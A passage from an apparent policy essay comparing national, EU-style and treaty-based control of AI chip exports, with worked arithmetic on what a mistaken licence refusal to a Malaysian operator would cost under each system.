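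Voters would have little control over a world agency. A Malaysian voter helps elect a parliament, which supports a government, which would appoint a delegate with one vote on the board that supervises the agency's staff. At the next election, that voter would have to weigh a bad decision about chips against taxes, schools and every other issue, and much of the evidence about the decision would be secret. When BIS neglected its checks in China, a separate inspector general found out. A world agency could also have an auditor, but the governments that ran the agency would probably appoint the auditor.

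People would also have nowhere else to go. Follesdal describes how the head of a tribe in the early Ganda kingdom, in what is now Uganda, could withdraw from the chief's authority, which gave the chief a reason to serve the tribes well. Buyers have similar protection when several countries can supply the same chips. Suppose each supplier wrongly refuses an honest buyer 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one supplier, the buyer has a 20% chance of getting nothing. With three, the chance is

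0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

A choice of suppliers also helps dangerous buyers, because each extra supplier makes a ban less reliable. A single authority stops more dangerous sales because the buyers it refuses have fewer alternatives, but for the same reason it can do more harm to honest buyers. An independent appeal would reduce that harm without adding suppliers, because the reviewers could see the evidence against a buyer, which a rival supplier might not have.

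These are strong objections to a world authority with an off-switch, but many of them also apply to the United States today. A Malaysian operator can't vote in American elections or easily buy advanced chips that American rules don't cover. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to most of the world, and a change in American policy was enough to end it. Keeping control at the national level doesn't prevent a dangerous concentration of power if one nation has most of that control.

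Even so, other countries can limit American power in ways that nobody could limit a true world authority. The Dutch can refuse to cooperate, Malaysia can turn inspectors away, and China can develop its own chips. The abuses of American power are a good reason to make the US government answer to outsiders, but not to give an international agency even more power. An agency that could only inspect sites and publish its findings would be much less dangerous, because governments would still decide how to respond.

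### One mistaken refusal under three systems

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 2,000 H100s to serve local hospitals. Officials refuse a licence because they mistake one of its tenants for a firm of the same name owned by a Chinese company.

Under the national system, BIS decides each application. An applicant can respond before a refusal becomes final and then appeal to the head of BIS. The 2018 export control law exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers.

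If the supplier and host states shared a system like the EU's, the exporter's national authority would still decide whether to allow the export, but under shared law. The exporter could sue in a national court, as Fritz Werner did over its furnace for Libya, and that court could ask a shared court to interpret the law.

Under a treaty like the one Belfield proposes, an international agency would judge whether Malaysia met its safeguards, and supplier states would withhold chips if it didn't. If the agency was mistaken about the tenant, it might wrongly fail the whole country.

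| | National | EU-style | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | BIS | The exporter's national authority, under common law | Supplier states, following the agency's finding |
| Who can appeal? | The applicant, mainly within BIS | The exporter, in court; the operator if the law allows it | Malaysia's government, unless the treaty lets companies complain |
| Who bears a wrongful refusal? | The operator and the hospitals | The operator and the hospitals, until a court corrects it | Potentially every chip buyer in Malaysia |
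| Who bears a wrongful approval? | Potential victims anywhere | Potential victims anywhere | Potential victims anywhere |

The cost of a wrongful refusal depends on how quickly someone corrects it, as well as on how often. Suppose the operator would have earned $2 million a month from the chips for three years. If an internal review takes three months and corrects 20% of mistakes, the average loss is

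0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 36 = 29.4 months of income,

or about $59 million. If a court takes 18 months but corrects 60% of mistakes, the average loss is

0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 36 = 25.2 months,

or about $50 million. The court corrects three times as many mistakes but reduces the loss by only 14%, because it takes so long. If it took six months, the loss would fall to $36 million.

The treaty could produce the most expensive mistake. If the finding against Malaysia stopped 20 similar operators from getting chips for a year, they would lose

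20 × 12 × $2 million = $480 million.

The treaty could avoid this by having the agency judge each operator separately, though that would take many more inspectors.

If officials make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous sale, the people it could harm have no practical way to appeal under any of the three systems, because they won't know about the licence. Another government might object on their behalf. In the EU-style system, the authority would have to consult any member that had recently refused an essentially identical sale. Under the treaty, a member could ask the agency to investigate. Under the national system, other governments might not hear about the sale until the chips had arrived.
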